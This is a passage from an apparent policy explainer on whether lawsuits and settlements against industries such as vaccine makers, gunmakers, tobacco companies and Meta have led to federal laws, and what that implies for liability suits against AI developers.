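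A settlement can include terms that a legislature might not be able to impose. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of a law against addictive feeds but blocked its rule on hiding like counts from minors. Eleven months later Meta agreed in a settlement to hide them. Attorneys general could likewise ask an AI developer to accept outside audits or limits on a chatbot's output, though the settlement would again cover only the company that signed it.

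### Do lawsuits lead to federal laws?

Large verdicts can make an industry want a federal law, but usually one that protects it from more lawsuits. After lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several makers out of the market, Congress passed a 1986 law that limited suits and created a fund for injured children, paid for by a tax on each dose. The law also required doctors to report certain reactions. Congress asked less of gunmakers. After dozens of cities began suing them in the late 1990s, it barred most such suits in 2005 and required little beyond safety locks on new handguns.

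Tobacco companies failed to get the same protection. In 1997 they agreed with state attorneys general to pay $368.5 billion and accept federal regulation in exchange for limits on lawsuits, but Congress had to approve the deal. Senators raised the price and removed much of the protection, so the companies turned against the bill. In June 1998 its supporters fell three votes short of ending debate. The companies settled with most states that November for $206 billion. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco until 2009.

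The social media cases have not produced a federal law either. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the Meta ruling should prompt Congress to act (KUNM, *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers*, 2026). Meta now has a reason to want its rivals to face the same rules, and it has publicly urged them to adopt similar protections. But the verdicts also made existing lawsuits more valuable, which gave Senator Maria Cantwell and the trial lawyers more reason to oppose any bill that might weaken those lawsuits.

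Boone reports that OpenAI answered California's suit partly by offering to help develop safety standards "for the entire industry." If AI companies start losing large cases, they may accept mandatory testing and incident reports in return for limits on liability, much as vaccine makers accepted a tax and a compensation fund. Congress has made a smaller trade of this kind in CIRCIA, which keeps companies' cyberattack reports out of court. A broader trade would need the support of senators such as Josh Hawley, who wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause.
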